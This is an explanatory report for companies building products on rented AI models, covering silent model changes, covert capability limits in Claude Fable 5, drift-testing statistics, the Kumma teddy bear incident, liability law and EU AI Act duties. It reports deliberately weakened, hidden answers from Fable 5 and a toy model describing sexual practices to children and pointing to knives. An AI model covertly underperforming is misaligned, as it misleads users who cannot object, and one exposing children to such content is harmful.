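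- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save time by deleting the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
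- On 16 April it told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product. The second passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic had tested the third for several weeks and found no harm. It found a 3% drop on one test only later, when it ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the system prompt removed. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version its customers use.

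The changes didn't affect Anthropic's API, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents. A deployer could therefore have had the problem in its own product without using Claude Code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and for what. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open with them, pointing out that it had documented the causes in full and shipped the fixes. That is a fair point, and few companies publish so much about their own mistakes. But a deployer whose product gets worse in March needs to know in March, because an explanation in late April comes too late to inform what it tells customers in between.

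### Requests that went to a different model

In September 2025, ChatGPT began moving sensitive conversations to a more cautious model, even when the user had chosen another. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of paying users who wanted to keep the model they had picked.

Something similar happened in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* says automated monitors would check requests to new models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for signs of suspicious hacking activity, and warns that legitimate security work might suffer while OpenAI adjusted the monitors. When Codex flagged a user, it sent that user's requests to the older GPT-5.2. On 12 February a paying customer noticed that the tool was suddenly slower and different, switched on its logs and saw that "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" had answered. The customer posted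 the log on the forum Hacker News as *Ask HN* (2026). The log doesn't show why the model changed.

In a statement copied into the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI told users who had been rerouted from the newer model how to verify themselves and get it back. It also said it planned to add notices to Codex, so it had started rerouting users before Codex could notify them. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that users were seeing a notice by the end of April.

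OpenAI treats API customers differently. If it detects too much suspicious traffic, it can temporarily revoke access to the model and return a "cyber_policy" error, according to its developer documentation. The error interrupts the deployer's product, but the deployer at least knows that the promised model is unavailable.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went further when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 visibly handed requests about hacking or biology to an older model, but it answered requests about developing advanced language models itself, with deliberately weakened answers. The original system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model, described the safeguards that weakened these answers as "not visible to the user". A passage quoted by Willison (2026) lists the methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while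 it works, or applying a small amount of extra training.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the paragraph was in a 319-page document and that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

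Anthropic gave speed as its reason for hiding the limits. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, it said, can be narrower and wrongly catches fewer people. The argument is serious, but a hidden safeguard leaves the people it does catch unable to object or to try another model. Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limits visible. Its *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry dated 11 June.

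The 0.03% figure should not reassure a deployer much, because the affected requests were not spread evenly. A furniture shop would probably never have triggered the limits, while a company selling programming help to AI developers might have triggered them daily. Testing would have been unlikely to reveal the limits, since at that rate 10,000 ordinary test questions would produce about three weakened answers, each labelled with the expected model name.

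In April, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. The company might distinguish between degrading a model and restricting a risky use of it, but a customer who received a weakened answer in June could not have told the difference. A deployer that had repeated the April statement to its own customers would have needed to read the June document very closely to know that it should stop repeating it.

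### Filters that change after launch

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on the model that took effect at once and required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the cloud hosts to follow. A provider's promise to give notice before retiring a model does not protect a deployer from such an order. *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe, advised companies not to let anything critical depend on a single model.

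Fable 5 came back with a new filter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained the filter to block their technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A deployer that had tested its programming assistant in early June therefore had out-of-date results in July, even though the model's name had not changed.

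The filters also vary by host and by model. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology filter on its own services on 6 August and planned to update the cloud hosts later, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. For a time, the same question could get an answer through one supplier and a refusal through another. Claude Opus 5 doesn't pass biology questions to another model, but its successor Opus 5.5 does, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A company with a biology product could therefore get worse answers after upgrading to Opus 5.5.

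These filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A safety sheet for a cleaning chemical in the furniture assistant's database might trigger one, even if the shopper asked only how to remove a stain.

The deployer's own software determines what happens next. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a filter stops a request before the model has written anything, the API returns a successful response with no text and a code marking it as a refusal. A program that checks only for errors would show the shopper a blank reply. The deployer can instead ask Anthropic to pass refused requests to another Claude model. It can name up to three models itself or leave the choice to Anthropic. If it leaves the choice to Anthropic, it doesn't know in advance which model will answer, because Anthropic doesn't publish its choices for each model and may change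 its recommendations.

The response identifies the model that answered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* reports that the institute's testing software saves this information for every answer. A deployer that does the same can tell a customer which model wrote a disputed reply.

### What a dated snapshot prevents

Software companies often reassure customers by saying that they have "pinned" the model, meaning that they use a snapshot and not an alias. This protects against fewer kinds of change than it seems to:

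| Kind of change | Example | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider points an alias at a new version | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes |
| The model provider changes the instructions or settings in its own product or toolkit | Claude Code, spring 2026 | No |
| The model provider adds or adjusts a filter | Fable 5, July 2026 | No |
| The model provider sends the request to another model | Codex, February 2026 | No |
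| A fault on the servers damages the answers | Claude, August 2025 | No |
| The model provider retires the model | Claude Opus 4.5, January 2027 | No, but the version stays the same until then |

A deployer can reduce its exposure to the second kind of change by calling the API directly and writing all the instructions itself. It can do little about the next three except watch for them.

A deployer that pins a snapshot misses the improvements an alias would bring, and when the provider retires that snapshot, the deployer may have to adapt to a year or more of changes at once. Pinning is still usually better for the furniture shop, because the software company can choose when to switch and test the new version first.

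A customer can't always tell from a model's name whether the version is fixed. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 has both a dated name and a plain one, while its models from Opus 4.6 onwards are listed without a date. The deployer has to check the documentation to see whether such a name can be reassigned to a different version. In a forum post called *Clarification needed*, an OpenAI customer asked whether the shutdown of "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", due on 10 December 2026, would also end the plain name "gpt-5-mini". If a plain name survives after its snapshot has gone, it has to point to another model, and software that uses the name will keep running on a model nobody at the deployer has tested.

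### How much warning a deployer gets

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later, a period that includes the Christmas holidays. After that date, requests to the model will fail.

Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* used to promise longer notice. A version from about autumn 2024 offered at least six months for all but its oldest models, and it listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as available. Anthropic gave 76 days' notice when it retired that model in October 2025. A software company that had relied on that page to promise its own customers six months' notice would have fallen more than three months short. It would have had no obvious claim against Anthropic, whose terms allow it to change them on 30 days'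 notice.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a general model and at least three months' for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding, according to its *Deprecations*. It allows itself a faster timeline if safety or compliance concerns require one. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model becomes generally available on its platform, but it too reserves the right to retire a model with less notice in an emergency. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives its first warning 14 days before removing a model, according to its *Model Support Policy*.

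A deployer that uses a cloud platform has to check the platform's dates, because Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude set their own schedules. Anthropic advises anyone on a cloud platform not to rely on getting an email.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The dispute over whether models get worse after release goes back to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 the same tasks. The model's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had damaged its best model.

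The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had treated a change in behaviour as a loss of ability. All the numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither was much good at the task. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code was right.

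Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers to the test and still measured a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They linked this to the June version's tendency to ignore the instruction to reason step by step. That tendency is also a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have reversed it.

The objection is a good one against the claim that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, but it helps a deployer less. If the software company's program expects bare code and the model starts adding formatting marks, the product breaks, however capable the model still is. The difference between changed behaviour and lost ability still matters for the repair, because the company can adapt its software or prompt to new behaviour but can't restore a lost ability.

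### How many questions it takes to notice

A deployer can look for such changes by regularly asking the model the same kinds of questions and counting the correct answers. Detecting a small decline takes a large test, because a model's score varies by chance even when the model hasn't changed. Deployers can't always remove that variation. Anthropic's recent models, for instance, no longer accept the setting that reduces randomness.

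Suppose the furniture assistant gets 95% of questions right, and the software company wants to notice if this falls to 92%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants 80% power to notice a real fall. The number of questions it needs before the change, and again after it, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the old success rate and *p*₂ the new one. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80% power. With the assistant's numbers:

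*n* = 7.84 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ 0.03² = 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The company therefore needs about 1,055 questions before and as many after, or 2,110 in all. If a person spends a minute marking each answer, that comes to 35 hours of work. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Correct before | Correct after | Questions needed each time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 85% | about 140 |
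| 95% | 90% | about 430 |
| 95% | 92% | about 1,055 |
| 95% | 94% | about 8,150 |

Testing with 100 old customer questions would easily reveal a collapse like the one some resellers' customers suffered, but would detect a fall from 95% to 92% only about one time in seven.

The company needs fewer questions if it asks exactly the same ones each time and looks only at those whose result changed. If 5% of the questions go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the overall fall is still three percentage points, but about 610 questions are enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot between runs.

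Frequent testing requires still more questions. A company that tests weekly and wants no more than a 5% risk of any false alarm in a year must use a much stricter threshold, and then needs about 2,300 separate questions per test to detect the same fall. A monthly test, repeated whenever the result looks bad, is more realistic for a small firm.

The same formula helps to explain why so few people could prove anything in August 2025. Suppose every misrouted request to Claude had produced a wrong answer, which is far too pessimistic. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the assistant's score would have dropped from 95% to 94.24%, and the software company would have needed about 13,800 test questions both before and after the change to notice. On Bedrock, where the rate peaked at 0.18%, it would have needed about 260,000. In the worst hour on Anthropic's own service, about 70 would have been enough,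 but only if the company had tested in that hour.

Making a test larger doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's tests missed its model's flattery because none of them measured it. The software company should therefore write test questions for each promise it has made. If it promised that the assistant never invents a discount, some of the questions should imitate shoppers who beg for one.

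Even then, a promise that the assistant will never invent a discount is hard to support. If it passes 1,000 such questions without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 similar conversations a month would produce about 30 invented discounts.

### What a small deployer can promise

The software company can't honestly promise that its assistant will behave the same way throughout a one-year contract. The contract templates by Bridge and colleagues include a right to stay on a fixed version of the model, but the company can grant that right only for as long as its supplier keeps the version available. A customer that signed such a clause for Claude Opus 4.5 in early November 2026 would have had less than three months on that version.

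As with data deletion, the company can still promise what it controls itself, for example:

> The assistant currently runs on the model version named in this contract. If that model declines a question, a second named model answers or we pass the question to a person. We test the assistant every month with 600 questions and send you the results. We will tell you about any change that affects its answers within five working days of learning of it. We will also tell you at least 30 days before we replace the model, unless our supplier or the law gives us less time.

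Giving 30 days' notice leaves the company about a month of Anthropic's 60-day notice period to choose and test a replacement. The exception covers a sudden withdrawal like the one in June 2026. Some customers will want firmer notice terms, and the US government has proposed making change notices mandatory for its contractors.

The duty to report a change begins when the company learns of it, so the company has to keep checking for changes. It should subscribe to its supplier's status page and retirement notices, read the safety document for each new model, and save the model name returned with each answer. If it ignores these sources and its customers discover a change first, it will struggle to argue that it didn't know.

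The software company could let a customer leave without penalty if the assistant scores below 90% in two monthly tests in a row. With 600 questions per test, an assistant that still gets 95% right will almost never score below 90%, while one that has dropped to 88% will do so in about nine tests out of ten. The customer gets a remedy without having to prove who caused the decline, and the software company risks losing a subscription but doesn't owe damages that it couldn't recover from its supplier.

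## The Kumma teddy bear: safety claims resting on another company's model

Regular testing helps only if the deployer tests for the people who will use the product. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of talking toys that run on AI models. One of the toys, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma, discussed sexual practices and gave directions for finding knives. The bear's maker, FoloToy, had licensed the model from OpenAI, which considered child safety FoloToy's responsibility.

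### What FoloToy told parents

Singapore-based FoloToy sold Kumma as a friend for "both kids and adults". Its website also described the bear as intelligent and safe, according to Malwarebytes' *AI teddy bear for kids responds with sexual content* (2025). The claim was vague. PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) notes that FoloToy gave no age range and, unlike some competitors, did not claim to have built robust safeguards. Still, a parent reading a page that sells a teddy bear for kids could reasonably take "safe" to cover what the bear says.

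Curio, which makes a talking toy rocket, was more specific. Its app told parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". But the rocket readily talked about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology when the user's age was set to five. Curio's promise is easier to prove false than FoloToy's, although Curio's toy behaved much better.

Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model from a menu on FoloToy's website, such as Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. FoloToy's claim that the bear was safe therefore had to be true for every model on the menu.

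### What PIRG found

The researchers bought four toys, but one could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. They asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. Some conversations were short, and others lasted ten minutes to an hour. The long ones mattered because, that August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

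In short conversations, all three toys tended to avoid mature topics. Kumma was the least careful about dangerous objects. When running on GPT-4o, it said where the user might find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. Its step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral's model, so OpenAI's model did not produce every bad answer.

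The longer conversations with GPT-4o went much worse. After a researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma described several sexual practices and asked which one sounded most fun. In other sessions, it brought up sexual role play involving teachers and students, and parents and children, though no researcher had suggested it.

The researchers were adults, and in the worst conversation they asked persistently about sex. They concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. They present their results as a sample, so the report shows what Kumma could produce but not how often a child would hear it. The results are still strong evidence against a claim of safety, because a toy for small children shouldn't be able to hold these conversations at all.

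Curio's privacy notice lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may also have used an OpenAI model. If it did, much of the difference between the two toys probably came from the safeguards each toymaker added. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Curio doesn't disclose which model it uses.

### The suspension and the bear's return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access the day after PIRG published its report. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit of all of them. Kumma was back on sale later that month after what FoloToy called a "full week of rigorous review", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. FoloToy claimed to have strengthened its content moderation and child-safety safeguards, a firmer promise than it had made before the scandal.

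It is unclear which model the bear used after its return. FoloToy's website named ByteDance's Coze platform, according to the news agency AFP. But Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the bear's menu and concluded that OpenAI had restored access. OpenAI denied this to Mashable but did not explain how its models could appear to work in the bear (*ChatGPT in children's toys*, 2026).

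In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, and OpenAI still said it had revoked the company's access. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that FoloToy may have been lying about the model or have opened a new account under another name. It could also have bought access from an unofficial reseller. FoloToy was deceiving parents if it lied about the model, but if it used a new account or a reseller, OpenAI's suspension had failed.

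PIRG tested Kumma again in December, and the bear deflected the questions about kink and matches. R.J. Cross, who led the original tests, called this "kind of the bare minimum". Cross repeated the original questions, so the result shows that FoloToy had fixed the failures PIRG had published, but it is weaker evidence that FoloToy had fixed any others. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found the problem beyond FoloToy, with 27% of outputs from three other AI toys unsuitable for children.

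### OpenAI's rules and its checks on developers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force when PIRG published, prohibited developers from exposing minors to sexual or violent content, but did not prohibit children's toys. OpenAI's services agreement allowed minors to use its services with a parent's consent. Yet OpenAI told PIRG that it did not permit anyone under 13 to use any of its models. A toymaker could therefore sell a product built on OpenAI's models for young children, even though OpenAI did not offer the models to those children directly.

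Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The following month OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications, and relied on automated and manual monitoring.

PIRG tested sign-up at five model providers under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG wanted to build and whether it was for minors. Applicants can lie, but asking gives the provider a list of companies to watch. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the five platforms in less than 15 minutes each. Google bans its models from products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed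 to use them.

OpenAI runs automated classifiers that look for harm to minors, and gives developers free moderation tools. Whether or not the classifiers had flagged anything, OpenAI did not suspend FoloToy until PIRG published its findings. Kumma would have been hard to catch this way, because explaining bondage to an adult breaks no rule. OpenAI's software would have to infer that the listener was five from the conversation or the developer's instructions. Asking at sign-up whether children would use the product would have given OpenAI a reason to check.

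OpenAI may not always know that a toymaker is using its models. In December 2025 PIRG reported similar problems with a toy bunny from the Chinese company Alilo, which advertised it as running on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from the toymaker's domain, according to Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

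Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required companies that resell direct access to its models to get its approval first. This should make it harder for a suspended developer to regain access through a reseller. But the rule exempts companies that only build a model into their own product, so a toymaker doesn't need approval.

### Toymaker or model provider

FoloToy chose to put a general-purpose model into a teddy bear, offered parents alternative models and called the result safe. An hour of testing could have revealed the problem. OpenAI, by contrast, sells many developers access to its models and cannot test every product they build. It told Mashable that its licensees are solely responsible for what their products produce.

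FoloToy also couldn't defend itself in California by blaming the model. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that the maker of a finished product cannot escape liability by tracing a defect to a supplier's component.

The argument against OpenAI begins with what it knew. It had announced a partnership with the toymaker Mattel in June 2025, written rules about minors, and publicly described the weakness that appeared in Kumma's long conversations. It also earned money from developers' use of its models and needed only a day to suspend FoloToy. Park (2026), writing as PIRG's president in *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, objects to AI companies outsourcing child safety to third parties that the public knows nothing about.

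Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, told Mashable that some liability should probably stay with OpenAI because its size and resources make it better at detecting risks. Chien suggested a programme for vetted partners, with training or certification before they get access. If a provider only suspends developers afterwards, Chien said, "the damage has already been done".

OpenAI had good reason to know that toymakers used its models, but it could know that without knowing what Kumma would say. FoloToy had the better opportunity to find out and made the safety claim to parents, so it deserves most of the blame for the bear. OpenAI is more to blame for letting toymakers sign up without answering any questions about children, a flaw that was easy to fix and affected every toy built on its models.

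Parents can't judge the toymaker or its model provider if they don't know which model is in the toy. Mashable reports that OpenAI's terms prohibit licensees from disclosing, without written permission, that they use its technology, although developers using its API may name the specific model. In a letter in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, more than 100 groups and experts asked toymakers to reveal their models, tests and safeguards.

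### When a component supplier is liable

OpenAI's contract can make FoloToy solely responsible as between the two companies, but an injured child who never signed it can still sue OpenAI for negligence or a defective product.

Many American courts follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, when someone sues the supplier of a component. The supplier can be liable in either of two situations:

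- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A parent relying on the first rule could argue that GPT-4o was defective because its safeguards weakened in long conversations. OpenAI would reply that a model that will discuss sex with adults isn't defective, and that FoloToy created the danger by putting it in a teddy bear. The second rule would be harder to use, because selling a standard service to a company that signed up online is not normally substantial participation in the design of that company's product. A provider whose engineers helped write a toy's instructions would be more exposed to liability.

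A supplier doesn't become liable just because it knows how the buyer will use its component. In the *TMJ Implants* litigation (1996), patients sued DuPont after jaw implants containing its Teflon failed. DuPont knew about the use, but had warned the implant maker that it made Teflon for industrial purposes. A federal appeals court found that DuPont had no duty to warn the patients. OpenAI could compare DuPont's warning to the implant maker with its own rules for developers.

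However, DuPont lost control of the Teflon when it sold it, whereas a provider that runs its own model generates every reply and can stop at any time. A court might therefore expect more of the provider. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court allowed a supplier of dangerous material to leave warnings to a knowledgeable buyer, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to give them. By analogy, OpenAI would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a toymaker it had never asked about safety.

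A claim over Kumma would also need an injury. American product-liability law mainly compensates physical harm and property damage, and a disturbing conversation may cause neither. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American test of a technology supplier's liability for a chatbot is the lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, whose characters imitate people.

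Character's founders had developed chatbot technology at Google before leaving to start the company. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app originated at Google, that Google staff had warned of its dangers, and that Google later supplied the computing infrastructure the app needed. In August 2024 Google licensed Character's technology and rehired both founders. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character's model.

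In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where Garcia complained about the ideas the chatbots expressed. Under the same distinction, a parent suing over a talking bear would do better to complain that FoloToy built no age setting than that a particular sentence was harmful.

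Conway also refused to dismiss the claims against Google. She found that Garcia had plausibly described Google as the maker of a component by alleging that Google substantially participated in integrating its model into the app and that this made the app defective. Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google aided and abetted Character's wrongdoing. That claim required Google to have had actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and to have substantially helped with it, and Conway found the alleged internal warnings and the computing services sufficient at that stage.

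As in *Ambriz v. Google*, the judge only assumed the allegations were true and did not find that Google had done any of this. In January 2026, Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement left the component theory without a trial, an appeal or a final judgment.

The ruling offers only modest help to someone suing an ordinary model provider. Google's alleged involvement included the model's origins, the founders' earlier work and a large licensing deal, while FoloToy seems to have been an ordinary customer of OpenAI's API. The ruling shows that a court may let a claim against an upstream company proceed, but the plaintiff will probably need evidence of closer involvement than a standard subscription.

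### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges. OpenAI would count as a developer of the model, and FoloToy as a user of it and perhaps a modifier. Neither could argue that the bear had acted on its own, which is what Air Canada seemed to argue about its chatbot.

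Under AB 316, the plaintiff still has to prove the claim, and defendants can still contest causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. FoloToy could therefore blame OpenAI's model, and OpenAI could blame FoloToy's design. The statute gives no formula for dividing fault between them.

California's older rules do that, and the result depends on the type of claim. Suppose a child suffers $100,000 in economic losses, such as medical bills, and $400,000 in pain and distress. A jury finds both companies negligent and assigns 70% of the fault to the toymaker and 30% to the model provider. Each company is liable for all the economic losses but only its own share of the rest. If the toymaker has no money, the provider owes $100,000 + (30% × $400,000) = $220,000, and the child does not recover the other $280,000.

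If the claim is for a defective product and both companies were in its supply chain, either can owe the full $500,000. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court refused to let a bicycle company reduce what it owed by blaming the maker of a faulty part. The child could therefore recover $280,000 more if the court finds that the model was a defective component.

The provider could then use the toymaker's indemnity to try to recover what it paid, but the indemnity is worth little if the toymaker is a small overseas company that cannot pay. A provider that accepts developers without checking them therefore also takes a financial risk.

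### What a model's safety evaluation covers

A toymaker might defend the word "safe" by pointing to its supplier's published tests. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports that the model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of test cases in text and 93% in speech. Those figures help a deployer compare models and see which requests the provider tried to block, but they don't establish that a teddy bear built on the model is safe for a child.

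The main reason is that what counts as a failure depends on the audience. A calm explanation of bondage could pass a test designed for adults but would be unacceptable from a child's toy. Changing the pass mark to 99% wouldn't help, because that answer would still count as safe.

New instructions can also change the model's behaviour. Kumma asked follow-up questions to keep conversations going. These questions are charming in a conversation about dinosaurs, but they also invited users to continue conversations about sex. A test of the model without FoloToy's instructions might not reveal this.

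A toy that takes spoken input also needs speech recognition software. Miko 3, another toy in PIRG's tests, sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a violent shooting game, and began talking about the game with the user's age set to five. The language model was responding to the words it received, so testing that model alone would have missed the fault.

Longer conversations also carry more risk. Suppose a model gives an unsuitable reply 1% of the time, and a child hears 120 replies in an hour. If each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one unsuitable reply is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. The real risks aren't independent, and PIRG's results suggest that they can rise as a conversation continues. A test of single questions would make the toy look much safer than an hour of play would.

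FoloToy needed to test the finished bear, with its own instructions and voice, in long conversations that resembled children's play, and to repeat those tests for every model on the menu and after each update. Removing the menu would have been the easiest safety measure, because parents had little reason to choose a teddy bear's language model and FoloToy would have had only one to test.

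## The EU AI Act: information and duties along the value chain

A company that tests its own product still needs information about the model inside it. In the European Union, the AI Act requires model providers to supply some of that information. Companies that build AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, will also have to agree in writing with their suppliers on what else they need.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. It mostly gave companies more time. The National Law Review reports that the rules for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new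 date as 2 August 2028. Model providers' duties began earlier, on dates listed in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers, for models released from this date | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties of model providers, for older models | By 2 August 2027 |
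| High-risk rules for hiring tools and similar systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed to start the high-risk rules only when technical standards and guidance were ready. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan around those dates, but the standards may not be finished by then.

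### A hiring tool on a rented model

Suppose a software company in Lyon rents a model from an American model provider and builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A furniture shop in Rotterdam buys the tool to hire delivery drivers.

The Act assigns the same roles here as for the furniture assistant. The Lyon company is the tool's provider, specifically a downstream provider, and the shop is the AI Act deployer. The American company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a model that can do many different tasks.

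The tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example. The law exempts some tools that do only a narrow clerical task, such as converting every CV to the same layout. It never exempts a tool that profiles people, which includes ranking candidates on their personal qualities.

From December 2027, the Lyon company will therefore have to manage the tool's risks, test its accuracy, keep technical documentation, design it so a person can oversee it, and check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The shop has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell candidates that it is using the tool.

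A tool already on sale before the deadline is generally exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly. The Lyon company may not keep this exemption for long, because its supplier will eventually retire the model that does the ranking, and replacing it could well be a significant change.

The furniture shop's customer-service assistant is not high-risk. The software company behind it has to make sure shoppers know they are talking to an AI, but most of the duties above don't apply.

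### When someone else becomes the provider

A business that did not build a high-risk system can still end up with the provider's duties. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, sets out three ways this can happen:

- **Rebranding.** A recruitment agency sells the Lyon company's tool under its own name. The agency becomes the provider, although the two companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract.
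- **Substantial modification.** The agency changes the tool in a way that the Lyon company did not plan for when it assessed the tool, and the change affects whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.
- **A new purpose.** The shop takes a general assistant that nobody had classified as high-risk and sets it up to rank job applications.

The last of these could surprise a small business. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for CERRE, Schnurr (2026) thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably make the user its provider. A shop manager who sets up an office chatbot to sort job applications could therefore give the shop a provider's legal duties. The manager might argue that pasting in a few CVs once doesn't modify the chatbot's purpose, and the Act's text leaves room for that argument.

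The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That is fair to a company that never meant its chatbot to choose employees. But one sentence in the chatbot's terms can leave the shop with all of a provider's duties and no right to the original provider's help, and makers of general assistants have a strong reason to include that sentence.

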